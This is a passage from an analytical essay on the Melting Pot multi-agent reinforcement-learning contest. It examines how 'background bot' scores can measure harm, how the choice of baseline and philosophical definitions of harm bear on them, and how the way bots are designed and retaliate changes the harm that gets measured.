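These cases fit the organisers' observation that hand-written entries were harder on the bots, but the distinction between hand-written and learned entries wasn't always clear. Rookie, for example, added preset strategies to a learned policy. Learned agents could also turn out aggressive or cooperative depending on the rewards their team chose. Tess-v1 trained its agents by reinforcement learning and, in Territory: Rooms, gave them a reward of 1 for removing another player and 0.75 for claiming a wall. In the Prisoner's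 Dilemma, it gave them a reward of 30 for a cooperative encounter.

### An eliminated bot and a row of cleaners

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the harm with an episode of Territory: Rooms in which two focal agents coordinate to eliminate the only bot and then share the territory. They call this in-group coordination that leads to anti-social behaviour.

They don't name the team. They also don't describe how the bot was behaving, which makes the episode hard to judge. In one of the public scenarios for this game, the focal players are in the majority and the bot is an aggressor, so removing it could be self-defence. In another, the bot does nothing. It claims no walls and presumably earns nothing whoever it plays with, so removing it would leave the background score unchanged. The score would reflect harm only if the bot had been earning something or was about to. The episode does show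 that some entries could single out an unfamiliar bot and remove it, but one recorded example isn't enough to establish how often they did.

The appendix describes one Clean Up case as "not leading to an anti-social outcome necessarily". The bots there start cleaning the river if they see a focal agent clean. The focal agents line up to identify one another, start cleaning so that the bots join in, and then switch to eating apples all the time while the bots keep cleaning.

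This may leave the bots better or worse off, depending on what would have happened otherwise. If the river would have stayed dirty, they may be better off cleaning it for others and picking the apples that are left. They would probably do better still if the focal agents kept doing a share of the cleaning. The background score for this scenario would at least show how many apples the bots got, but the appendix doesn't give it. The focal agents are still free riding, in a fairly sophisticated way, because they had to do some cleaning to set it up.

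### What the organisers would change

One of the three lessons the organisers drew from the results was that hand-written policies were fitted more closely to the focal score than learned ones. They had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, but had not allowed for people writing that difference into a policy's rules. They concede that teams found loopholes.

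The contest ranked teams by an average of uncapped scores, so a team could rank highly by doing extremely well in a few substrates and badly in others, as the top two teams did. For example, a hypothetical team scoring 2.5, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1 in the four substrates would average 1.2 and beat a team that scored 1.1 in every one. The organisers also think that ranking teams on their scores in each substrate would have prevented this, and that more varied scenarios would have helped. This would make the winner a better all-rounder, but it would not by itself protect the bots, since a team could still exploit them in all four substrates.

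Trivedi and colleagues believe that several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent anti-social behaviour than a single focal score. They recommend that future work study the background bots' returns as a secondary metric, as the Melting Pot papers had proposed before the contest. The organisers' next event, announced in *The Concordia Contest*, moved to agents built on language models.

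A second metric would plausibly have changed what teams built. The winning team watched its agents play, found weaknesses in the score and adjusted the rules, and it could have done the same for a score that included the bots. But a new metric can have its own loopholes. A team rewarded for the bots' mean return might, for instance, help only the bots that are easiest to help.

### Did the top entries score well by cooperating?

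Tešić and colleagues asked whether the leading contest entries owed their focal scores to cooperative abilities. They used a measurement layout, a statistical method that infers an agent's abilities from the tasks in which it does well or badly. All five researchers were also among the contest report's authors.

Their data covered 26 submissions in the 51 final scenarios. The organisers had marked up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, as present or absent in each scenario. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only the demands associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a task harder. The seven remaining demands were reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, prosocial behaviour towards newcomers, and being a visitor.

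For each submission, the model estimates a separate ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$ and a single base chance $\rho$. In scenario $i$, let $\delta_{ij}$ be 1 if demand $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The expected score $\Lambda_i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

$$\Lambda_i=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_{ij},\qquad \lambda_{ij}=(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho+\delta_{ij}\,\theta_j.$$

Each demand contributes one factor, the matching ability if the demand is present or the base chance if it is absent. The factors are multiplied, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another.

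The winning team's best submission had an estimated base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity of 0.416. Under the model, its expected score in a scenario with none of the seven demands is 0.837⁷, or about 0.29. If reciprocity is the only demand, one factor of 0.837 becomes 0.416 and the expected score falls to about 0.14. One of Team 4's submissions had a base chance of 0.806 and a reciprocity of 0.834. Its expected score is lower than the winner's without any demand, at 0.22, but higher with reciprocity, at 0.23.

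This fits the rules the winning team wrote for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of the public scenarios for that game contain bots that cooperate until other players have defected against them a set number of times, then defect permanently. An agent that defects from the start soon loses their cooperation. By contrast, the winner's estimate for being a visitor was 0.974, higher than its base chance, so it did better when bots were in the majority.

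Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries had more ability in reciprocity and convention following. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure differed little between entries. They conclude that the leading submissions plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. Several learning-based submissions had base chances about as high as the winner's, so hand-written rules do not mainly explain this advantage, though they do mainly explain the worst background results.

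The link between high scores and high base chances is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's structure nearly guarantees it. A scenario with one demand still has six factors equal to the base chance, so an entry that scores well almost everywhere will get a high base chance, whatever the reason for its scores. The differences in reciprocity are more informative because they come from comparing an entry's results with and without a particular demand. Tešić and colleagues warn that some demands occur in only a few scenarios, which leaves estimates of the matching abilities uncertain, and that they didn't model the effect of the substrate.

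Besides the duplicates, Tešić and colleagues dropped six demands because these were not associated with lower scores. A scenario with "no prosocial demand" in the model may therefore still have called for one of those six kinds of cooperation.

The analysis uses only focal scores, so it gives only indirect evidence about the bots' welfare. An entry can score well without cooperating and still do no harm. For example, in the public Territory: Rooms scenarios with idle bots, focal players can keep claiming walls without the bots' help, and the idle bots have no return to lose.

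## Compared with what does a low background score show harm?

A low background score shows harm only if the bots would have earned more in some other situation, and the evaluator has to choose that baseline. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues proposed checking whether the bots' return is "negatively impacted by the introduction of the focal population", which suggests comparing the bots' returns with and without the focal players. Their appendix and the charts from the 2023 contest instead compare focal populations with each other, so they can't show whether the bots would have earned more without any focal players.

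"Without any of them" needs explaining, because players normally fill every place in a substrate. Agapiou and colleagues describe a 2022 version of the suite that can build a substrate for fewer players, within limits set for each game. But having fewer players changes the game. In Clean Up, four players would have more apples each and fewer players to clean the river. To keep the game the same, the evaluator has to put something in the focal places.

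### Four ways to fill the focal places

The formula for the background score works for any population in the focal places, trained or not. Write $f$ for the tested population and $b$ for the population that serves as the baseline. The effect of $f$ on the bots is

$$\Delta(f,b)=\bar{R}_{\mathrm{bg}}(f\mid\mathcal{M},\mathbf{c},g)-\bar{R}_{\mathrm{bg}}(b\mid\mathcal{M},\mathbf{c},g).$$

Both terms use the same substrate $\mathcal{M}$, background population $g$ and arrangement of places $\mathbf{c}$, and they average over the same bots' places. A negative result means the bots earned less with the tested population than with the baseline.

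In the invented Clean Up example, the four bots averaged 10 apples with the first focal population and 20 with the second. Suppose the same bots would average 18 with three more bots of their own kind, 12 with three idle agents and 5 with three agents that act at random. The table gives the first population's effect relative to each baseline.

| In the focal places | Question | Bots' mean return | Effect of the first population |
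|---|---|---|---|
| Another trained population | Which of the two is better for the bots? | 20 | −10 |
| More bots of the same kind | Do the bots earn less than they would among themselves? | 18 | −8 |
| Idle agents | Do the focal agents' actions cost the bots anything? | 12 | −2 |
| Random agents | Are the trained agents better for the bots than agents that learned nothing? | 5 | +5 |

Leaving aside the other trained population, the same 10 apples can correctly be described as a harm of 8, a harm of 2 or a benefit of 5, depending on the baseline. The second population's 20 apples exceed all three baselines, so the claim that it benefits the bots is much safer.

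One baseline fills all seven places with bots from the background population and averages the scores over the same four places as before. If all places in the game are alike, this average has the same expected value as the average over all seven, so the baseline measures how well the bots do on their own. It suits the idea of newcomers joining an established group, but in some groups the bots do badly together. Seven of the free-riding Clean Up bots, for example, would soon have no apples to eat. Against this baseline, a focal population that also never cleaned would look harmless, and one that cleaned a little would look generous.

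In a zero-sum game, the baseline of bots playing each other can be calculated without a run. If the two sides are alike and use bots from the same population, the bots' expected return is 0. In Capture the Flag, selfish A3C teams averaged −12.8 against four bots, so they raised those bots' return by 12.8 over this baseline.

For comparison, an evaluator could fill the focal places with **idle agents**, like the bot in several Collaborative Cooking scenarios that never moves or helps. Idle agents still take up room, and in a kitchen called Cramped, the motionless bot blocks one of the supply points. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff depends on the proportions of the items that each player has collected. An idle agent has collected none, so the printed formula divides zero by zero, and the evaluator would have to find out what the software does in that case.

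A background score can be compared with what the bots earn alongside random agents. The benchmark's designers already ran random agents in every scenario to help set the scale for focal scores, so this baseline only requires recording what the bots earned. But random agents do a lot of damage, so an agent can be better for the bots than random agents are and still harm them considerably. In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the ten available actions fires the beam, so a random agent tries to fire it on about a tenth of its steps and may hit a bot a second time, which carries a 10-point penalty. In Territory: Open, a random agent's shots can eliminate players and destroy resources.

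**Another trained population** is a sensible baseline for a developer who must release one of two candidates. Beyond that choice, the comparison has no fixed meaning, because whether one candidate looks harmful depends on the other.

Subtracting any baseline adds that baseline's sampling error to the result. If the average background score and the average baseline score each have a standard error of 1.5 apples, their difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2}$, or about 2.1. The harm of 2 apples relative to idle agents could then easily be chance, but the harm of 8 relative to the bots' own kind would be hard to explain by chance.

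### Why 0 need not mean harm, nor 1 benefit

A normalised background score sets the worst tested population at 0 and the best at 1, but the worst population may not have harmed anyone. Suppose the bots would earn 18 apples each among themselves, and earn between 20 and 30 with the tested populations. The population at 20 scores 0, although each bot earned 2 more apples with it. If the bots would instead earn 12 apples each with idle agents, and earn between 4 and 11 with the tested populations, the best population scores 1, although each bot earned 1 fewer apple with it than with idle agents.

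Putting the baselines on the same scale would solve this problem. In the invented example with a range from 5 to 25, the first population's 10 apples become 0.25. The baseline with idle agents would be 0.35, and the baseline with the bots' own kind would be 0.65. A chart that marked both baselines would show the direction of every effect, even without raw returns.

Two anomalies in the 2022 focal scores, in Collaborative Cooking and Coins, illustrate how far the ends of the scale can be from any useful baseline. In Cooking, the random agent got the top score, which Agapiou and colleagues attribute to its staying out of the bots' way. In five of the seven kitchens, that scenario pairs one focal player with one skilled bot.

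If everyone in the kitchen gets the same reward, as the 2021 scores already suggested, the bots earned more with a random partner than with any trained one. The layout of one kitchen also suggests shared rewards, because the bot there can reach the ingredients but not the pots or the serving point, and would never earn anything if only the player who delivers a soup were rewarded. Leibo and colleagues also class the 2021 cooking games among those in which one player's behaviour affects the rewards of many. This evidence is indirect, so the result about the bots still depends on the assumption that rewards are shared.

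On that condition, every trained population harmed the bots relative to the random baseline. The random agent's own normalised score of 1 is still no sign of a benefit. It got the top score by contributing little or nothing, and a second skilled bot would probably have raised the returns much further, because the skilled bots learned a policy that depends on a partner doing its share. (The explanation can't apply to the kitchen where the bot has no access to the pots, since a bot there earns nothing unless its partner works.)

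In Coins, the random agent's very low score made every trained population look good. Two players pick up coins, half in one player's colour and half in the other's. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

A random agent can score far below zero, which raises a trained agent's normalised score. Suppose a game has 100 coins, and the bot and a trained agent both take coins of any colour. Each gets 50 coins, half of them in the other's colour, so each earns 50 − 2 × 25 = 0. A random agent might collect only 10 coins, five of each colour, and leave 90 to the bot. It then earns 10 − 2 × 45 = −80. If the best tested population earned 20, the trained agent's focal score of 0 would normalise to (0 + 80)/(20 + 80) = 0.8.

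The bot that played with the random agent earned 90 − 2 × 5 = 80. So the random agent, which sets the bottom of the focal scale, may be near the top of the background scale, because a greedy bot scores well with an incompetent partner. This happens only with bots that take coins of the random agent's colour. Agapiou and colleagues report the problem for all seven Coins scenarios, which is odd, because in one of them the bot is supposed to take only coins of its own colour, and a random agent could not then score below zero under the rules.

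### When there isn't enough for everyone

The greedy bot in the Coins example earns 0 with the trained agent. It would earn 100 if its partner stood still, so the trained agent lowers its score by 100 points compared with an idle partner. The trained agent doesn't lower the bot's score compared with another greedy bot, which would also take every coin.

Of the 100 points the bot lost, 25 came from ordinary competition for coins. The trained agent took 25 coins of its own colour, each of which would otherwise have given the bot 1 point. The other 75 points were lost because the agent also took 25 coins of the bot's colour, which hurt the bot more than it helped the agent. The bot lost 3 points each time, 1 for the coin itself and 2 for the penalty.

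It would be strange to call the 25 points harm in the same sense as the 75, because any participant who plays at all takes something. An evaluator who wants to leave such losses out could use as the baseline a restrained agent that takes only coins of its own colour. The bot would earn 75 with that partner, so the trained agent's effect would be −75, the part of the loss that restraint would have prevented.

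This is harder in games where the resource grows back. In Commons Harvest, the chance that an eaten apple regrows on a given step is 0.025 if there are at least three apples nearby, 0.005 if there are two, 0.001 if there is one and zero if there are none. While those conditions last, the average wait is 40, 200 or 1,000 steps. An apple taken from a full patch soon regrows, so the others lose little. Taking an apple from a nearly bare patch may slow the regrowth of everything around it for the rest of the episode, and taking the last one ends the patch. The agent gets one point for the apple in each case. Comparing the background score with an idle baseline gives only the total of these losses.

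How a restrained agent would behave also depends on what counts as a fair share. In Coins, the obvious answer is that each player takes only the coins of its own colour. In Commons Harvest, nobody owns the apples, and one could define restraint as leaving each patch able to recover, as taking no more than an equal share, or as both. Whether a background score shows harm depends on the definition chosen, so the evaluator should state it before running the test.

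### What philosophers mean by harm

Philosophers face the same difficulty in defining harm. According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues generalize the comparison by using a default action, such as a placebo when the question is about a drug, or the standard treatment when it is about a negligent doctor. They offer no general rule for choosing the default because they think no single choice suits every case. In Melting Pot, the question of whether the agents harmed the bots is therefore incomplete until someone names the baseline.

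The account has well-known problems, and most of them have counterparts in the games.

One problem with the simple account is that it treats a failure to help as harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a standard example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple account implies that Batman harmed him, which sounds wrong. In the invented Clean Up example, the bots earn 6 more apples with their own kind than with idle agents. So of the 8 apples they lose relative to playing with their own kind, 6 are help that other bots would have given, and 2 are a loss that idle agents would not have caused.

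Whether the 6 apples count as harm depends on whether the bots could expect the help. Beckers and colleagues compare a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips and nearly always gets one, with a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip. A customer who leaves no tip plausibly harms only the American waiter. Likewise, a player who never cleans the river plausibly harms the others only if the group has a practice of sharing the work.

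Another problem is pre-emption. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost his property anyway, so the comparison finds no harm, though Alice plainly robbed him. The same can happen when the baseline is a group of aggressive bots. If a focal player removes a bot that another bot would have removed a few steps later, the victim's return barely changes. Richens and colleagues solve the robbery case by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so the comparison is with a world where neither robs Bob. An evaluator could try something similar by replaying the other players' recorded moves with a different focal player, but those moves would soon stop making sense in the changed game.

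Sometimes a harmful act prevents something worse. If Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob and this stops Eve from stealing 2, Bob ends up a dollar richer than he would have been. Richens and colleagues distinguish the direct harm of the theft, which is 1 dollar, from its total effect, which is a benefit. A background score measures only total effects. In one Commons Harvest scenario, two bots strip the apple patches, and Agapiou and colleagues advise the focal players to hit them with the beam whenever they come too close to a patch. A bot loses time with each hit, but the patches that survive may give it apples later. The bots could end the episode with more apples than if they had never been hit.

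Beckers and colleagues prefer a default level of well-being to a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. If we set the level at 9 apples per bot, the first population's 10 apples are not a harm, even though the bots would have had 18 among themselves. At a level of 12, they are a harm, provided that the agents could have behaved in a way that left the bots with more. The second condition is useful for the altruistic Clean Up bots, which seldom stop to eat. They may fall below any reasonable level with every possible partner, in which case nobody has harmed them.

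The two groups criticised each other's definitions in 2022. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor took the default action, so the comparison shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default should be no treatment when the question is whether the drug itself did harm. Their counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' definition is an officer who doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. An enemy marksman then shoots the soldier, but if the officer had tried, a second marksman would have shot the soldier instead. The definition allows an analyst to hold fixed that the second marksman didn't fire, and the officer then counts as responsible for a death he couldn't have prevented.

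The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-defined notions. That advice is easy to follow with background scores, because a report can say "The bots earned 8 apples fewer than they would have among themselves." This finding is complete without the word "harm", and people who disagree about what the word means can all accept it.

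### Losses that an average hides

Even with a good baseline, the background score gives only the difference between gains and losses. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. The expected change in well-being, compared with the default action, equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. For $n$ bots, let $r_i$ be bot $i$'s return with the tested population and $b_i$ its return with the baseline. Then

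$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-b_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,r_i-b_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,b_i-r_i).$$

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms none.

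Suppose four bots would each earn 12 apples with idle agents. If they each earn 10 with the tested population, the average harm is 2 and no bot benefits. If they instead earn 20, 16, 2 and 2, the background score is still 10 and the net effect is still −2. But the average benefit is now 3 and the average harm is 5, because two of the four bots each earn 10 fewer apples than they would with idle agents.

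If evaluators can control the simulator's random numbers, they can replay an episode with the same bots in the same places and different agents in the focal places. Doctors have no such comparison, because they can't observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. The match won't be perfect, since different moves may also change where and when new apples appear, but it would still allow a separate estimate of each bot's loss. Evaluators would then have to choose how to combine the losses. Beckers and colleagues doubt that simply adding up people's harms, weighted by probability, is always appropriate.

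The same one-sided comparison can also serve as a training signal. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a reward that makes an agent take account of what it leaves behind for others. In their basic set-up, the agent acts alone and finishes, and then the others act according to fixed policies, much like Melting Pot's bots. Let $V(s)$ be the return that another agent can expect from state $s$ onward. If $s_0$ is the state at the start and $s'$ the state in which the agent finishes, one version of the reward adds a term proportional to

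$$\sum_{V}P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big).$$

The weights $P(V)$ allow for uncertainty about who the others are and what they want. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward for worsening another agent's prospects but gains none for improving them. Suppose two others could each expect 12 at the start and can expect 16 and 8 at the end. Their average is still 12, but the capped values are 12 and 8, which average 10, so the agent loses reward. This works only if each $V$ describes a single agent, because averaging several agents within one $V$ would hide the loss. Alamdari and colleagues also warn that the agent might still do damage and then do just enough good to make up for it.

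Alamdari and colleagues' baseline, the state of the world at the start, doesn't carry over well to games in which everyone acts at once. In Clean Up, the river gets dirtier on its own, so the bots' prospects may decline during the episode even if the focal agents do nothing wrong. Comparing the end with the beginning would wrongly attribute that decline to the agents. Comparing with a run in which the agents are idle avoids this error, because the river gets dirtier in that run too. For simultaneous play, Alamdari and colleagues drop the baseline and give the agent a share of the others' rewards, which encourages it to help them as well as to avoid hurting them.

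## How does the design of the bots change the harm that is measured?

The same behaviour by a focal population can deprive one group of bots of most of their return without reducing another group's. Much depends on the bots' design, which determines what a bot can lose and how it reacts to bad treatment.

### How designers build a bot

Leibo and colleagues build a bot in three steps: specification, training and quality control. The designer first decides how the bot should behave, then looks for a reward that will teach it that behavior. The designer can attach a reward to any event the game software registers, such as a player eating an apple or hitting someone with the beam, and can make the reward depend on who took part and where it happened. This makes a bot's task much easier to learn than a focal agent's, because a focal agent gets only the images and the game's ordinary reward.

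A bot must cope with focal agents it has never met, so the designers train it alongside some partners that are likely to behave as focal agents will. They usually leave these partners out of the final scenario. For Running with Scissors, they trained specialists in rock, paper and scissors together with "free" bots that learned from the game's ordinary reward.

Training partners can shape a bot as much as its own reward does. The aggressive bots that Agapiou and colleagues made for Territory: Rooms earned no reward for attacking, but became aggressive because they trained alongside bots that did. For Commons Harvest: Open, they made pacifist bots by penalising every use of the beam. For Allelopathic Harvest, they trained a larger group of bots and picked those that planted more green berries, or more red ones, than the rest.

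Some behaviour is hard to teach with a single reward, such as cleaning the river only while others clean it. For these cases the designers make **puppet bots**, whose learned behaviours a hand-written script switches on and off. One neural network learns all the behaviours. During training its goal changes at random intervals, and it earns a reward for pursuing the current one. If $g$ is the goal, $x$ is what the bot has observed and $a$ is an action, the network's policy is a mixture,

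$$\pi(a\mid x,g)=\sum_z \alpha_z\big(e(g)\big)\,\pi_z(a\mid x).$$

Here $e(g)$ is a list of numbers that represents the goal, each $\pi_z$ is one of several component policies, and the weights $\alpha_z$ are positive and add up to 1. A new goal changes the weights and therefore how the bot acts. At test time the script sets the goal, using rules that trigger specific behaviours when specific events occur. In a bot that retaliates, the script switches the bot from cooperating to defecting. The bot has learned everything else, such as how to find items and approach other players.

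A puppet bot is both scripted and trained, and a bot that does nothing presumably needs neither a script nor training, so dividing bots into scripted and trained ones is too simple. Not every bot is a puppet, since Leibo and colleagues say they use the method "sometimes", when one reward isn't enough. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* attributes all the contest's bots to the puppet method, but this doesn't fit the descriptions of the Allelopathic Harvest and Territory bots in the 2022 report.

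All bots stop learning before the test. They can still react to other players, since a fixed rule can make a bot cooperate at first and defect later.

For quality control, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes in which a candidate bot plays with other fixed bots, some familiar to it and some not. They reject a bot that was trained to bring about a certain event if it fails to do so. This should catch a cleaner that never cleans, but it could miss a rarer fault. If a bot misbehaves in 5% of episodes, the probability that all the episodes look normal is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for ten episodes and about 21% for thirty. The candidate meets only other bots, so the check can't show how it would respond if a new focal population did something none of those bots did. The check also covers only the bot's behaviour, so a bot can pass while earning almost nothing under the game's own rules.

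### The reward that counts

A bot's return is the substrate reward it collects, even if it learned from a different reward. Leibo and colleagues describe both the training and substrate rewards for King of the Hill, where two teams fight over the centre of the map. Some bots learned from a reward of 1 for each opponent they removed while their own team held the hill. In one scenario, bots trained this way wait at the other team's starting point and remove players as they appear. At test time only control of the hill earns reward, so these removals don't add to the bots' return unless they help the team hold it.

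The same applies to penalties used in training. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two players have to share a room full of apples and each guard one entrance. The designers didn't know how to train agents to trust each other this way, so they penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to guard one side and harvest only there. The penalty is absent at test time, so crossing the line doesn't itself lower a bot's return, even when a focal agent drives the bot across.

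The two rewards can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a cleaning bot in Clean Up was trained with a reward for each bit of pollution it removed. A focal agent that helps to clean leaves less pollution for the bot to remove, which would lower the bot's training reward if anyone still counted it. But more apples grow, so the bot's return may rise. An evaluator who defines a bot's interests as what it was trained to pursue would call this a loss, while the background score would show a gain or no change.

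The rewards used to train the bots also explain why some bots do so little to protect their returns. Unlike an ordinary selfish agent, a bot that learned only to clean has no reason to change its behaviour if others keep taking all the apples.

### What a bot has to lose

In a game without negative rewards, a bot can't lose more than it would have earned at the baseline. If $b_i$ is bot $i$'s return at the baseline and $r_i\ge 0$ its return with the tested population, then

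$$b_i-r_i\le b_i.$$

The altruistic cleaners in Clean Up rarely eat, so they have little return to lose. Neither Melting Pot paper gives that return as a number, but the rules and the scenario's description imply that it is low and probably not zero. If each cleaner would earn 4 apples at the baseline, even the greediest focal population could not lower that return by more than 4.

Other agents can gain a great deal from the bots' work. In the 2021 version of this scenario, the three exploiters (agents trained on the scenario itself) averaged 722.6 apples each, or almost 2,170 in total. The bots did most of the cleaning that made this possible, but the substrate's rules don't deduct any reward for cleaning, so the background score can't show their unrewarded work as a loss.

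Normalisation can make a small difference in apples look large, because it puts a range of 2 to 4 apples on the same scale as a range of 0 to 200.

The three free-riding bots in another Clean Up scenario depend on the focal players to clean. They get almost no reward if the focal population never cleans, but the same population would barely affect the altruists.

Bots that take turns fall between the two, and small details of their script affect how much they can earn. In the 2022 version, they clean and eat in alternating blocks of 200 steps. Over the first 1,000 steps, bots that start by eating have three eating blocks and those that start by cleaning have two. The bots that start by eating therefore have 50% more time to eat, though their first block comes before they have done any cleaning. With the 250-step blocks of the 2021 version, both groups would spend 500 of those steps on each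 activity.

The do-nothing bots in Territory: Rooms score zero because they claim no walls. Each claimed wall yields an average of 0.01 points per step once the paint has dried. The table shows a bot's expected loss if a focal agent permanently removes it with 800 steps remaining, assuming the bot would otherwise have kept all its walls.

| Bot | Walls it holds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
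| Holds a moderate territory | 20 | 0.01 × 20 × 800 = 160 |
| Has seized a large territory | 40 | 0.01 × 40 × 800 = 320 |

The same attack causes the largest measured loss for the bot that took the most, possibly by force, and none for the defenceless bot.

Bots that do nothing have a background score of 0 with every focal population, so the worst and best scores are equal and the normalised score is zero divided by zero. In one scenario of Territory: Open, a single focal player meets eight motionless bots. Agapiou and colleagues consider it rational for the player to claim a very large share of the map, or to remove every competitor at the start and claim all of it. The background score would be the same whether the player removed all eight bots or left them alone. The software records beam hits as events, so an evaluator could count the removals instead.

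A bot that does nothing can still earn reward in some games. If all players in Collaborative Cooking get the same reward, as the evidence discussed earlier suggests, a motionless bot earns as much as the partner who cooks. Its return can then rise and fall with the focal agent's skill, even though it behaves the same way as the motionless bots in Territory.

In Coop Mining, the bots' goals make some of them dependent on the focal players. Any player can mine iron alone for 1 point. Gold gives 8 points to each of two players, but only if exactly two mine it within three steps. One scenario puts five focal players with a bot that mines only gold, and another puts them with a bot that mines only iron. If the focal players all mine only iron, the gold miner scores nothing, while the iron miner can still score alone. The same focal behaviour therefore counts as a failure to help in the first scenario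 but not in the second.

Returns can also fall below zero. In Boat Race, two players row together, and a player who paddles loses 0.5 points when the partner flails an oar instead. A visitor that flails can impose large negative rewards on a bot trained always to paddle, but this penalty never applies to a bot trained always to flail.

### Bots that retaliate

Retaliation can reduce a bot's losses to an aggressor while increasing the bots' losses as a group. In the 2022 version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

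Suppose a bot meets the same focal agent ten times and the agent always defects. A bot that always cooperates earns 0. A bot that cooperates until the agent has defected $k$ times, and then always defects, earns 0 in the first $k$ meetings and 1 in each of the others, or $10-k$ in total. Against this second bot, the agent earns $5k+(10-k)=10+4k$. If both had always cooperated, each would have earned 30.

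| Bot | Bot's return | Bot's loss compared with 30 | Defector's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Retaliates after three defections | 7 | 23 | 22 |
| Retaliates after two | 8 | 22 | 18 |
| Retaliates after one | 9 | 21 | 14 |

The bot that retaliates soonest loses the least, and it also makes constant defection a bad strategy, because the defector earns 14 points instead of 30. An agent that worked out how many defections a bot tolerates could do better. If the bot tolerates one, the agent could defect once and then cooperate nine times, for 5 + 27 = 32 points. The bot would earn 27, a loss of only 3. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but advise against it, because an agent can't know in advance how much a bot will tolerate.

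These sums leave out what the bots do to each other. Leibo and colleagues explain that their retaliating bots, once provoked, defect "indiscriminately" on every later partner, not just the player who defected. Soon all the bots are defecting. The 2022 descriptions also say that the bots defect in all future interactions.

Suppose two bots, A and B, each retaliate after a single defection. A focal agent defects on A once, so A gets 0 instead of 3. The two bots then meet ten times. In the first meeting, A defects while B still cooperates, so A gets 5 and B gets 0. B then retaliates, and both defect in the other nine meetings, getting 1 each time. A earns 14 and B earns 9, for a total of 23 instead of the 60 they would have earned by cooperating. The focal agent's single defection therefore lowers the bots' combined score by 3 + 37 = 40 points, compared with 3 points if both bots cooperated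 unconditionally.

B loses 21 points without ever meeting the focal agent, and A, the original victim, loses 19. The background score includes both losses, which is right if it is meant to measure what the focal agent's presence led to. But most of the loss comes from a rule that makes the bots punish bystanders. If A had retaliated only against the focal agent, the meetings between A and B would still have produced 60 points.

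In a group of seven such bots, defection could spread from one bot to two, then four, then all seven in three rounds of meetings, if provoked bots met cooperative ones whenever possible. From then on, every meeting between two bots produces 2 points instead of 6. The total loss depends mainly on how many meetings are left, so an early defection is far worse for the bots than a late one. Leibo and colleagues think a focal agent's best plan is probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect, when there is no time left for retaliation. An agent that did this would lower the background score only slightly. In the two-player version of the game, the conflict can't spread because there is no third player.

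The losses are smaller in the real game. Players in the 2022 version start with one item of each kind, and their payoffs depend on the proportions they carry. A bot that collects four cooperation items then holds five of them and one defection item, so it plays five-sixths cooperation. It earns about 2.81 against a similar bot and 0.69 against an agent with the opposite mix, a loss of about 2.1 points instead of 3. The starting items also give an idle agent a defined payoff. The division by zero noted earlier arises under the 2021 rules, where inventories in this game start empty. Both players drop out for 50 steps after each encounter, which limits a player to fewer than 20 encounters in the first 1,000 steps, so ten is at least possible.

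Retaliation seems to have done little to hold back a selfish visitor in the 2021 results. Selfish A3C agents averaged 30.9 points as lone visitors among seven unconditional cooperators, 32.9 among bots that retaliated after one defection, and 52.3 among bots that retaliated after two. Retaliation may have had little effect because each episode had only about four rounds of encounters and a visitor could move on to a bot that nobody had provoked yet. But that doesn't explain why the visitor did so much better among bots that retaliated after two defections than among bots that never retaliated. The groups must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how quickly they sought an encounter. Separately made bots can differ in more than the trait a scenario is named after, so a change in scores between two scenarios doesn't measure the effect of that trait alone.

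Clean Up has a milder kind of retaliation, in which a bot cleans only while enough other players do. The 2021 version of one such bot needs one other cleaner, and the 2022 version needs two. Suppose exactly one of six focal players is always cleaning the river. The 2021 bot joins in, which makes two cleaners, the number the designers consider most efficient. The 2022 bot doesn't, and a single cleaner can't keep the apples growing fast. The focal players behave the same way in both cases, but with the 2022 bot there are far fewer apples for everyone, including the bot.

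There may also be too few focal players to meet the bots' threshold. In one 2022 scenario, two focal players join five bots that each wait until three others are cleaning. According to the description, at least three focal players have to clean once to get the bots started. If the description is accurate, no focal population could get the bots to clean unless one of the bots cleaned by accident, and the background score would be low for all focal populations.

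### Bots that follow a convention

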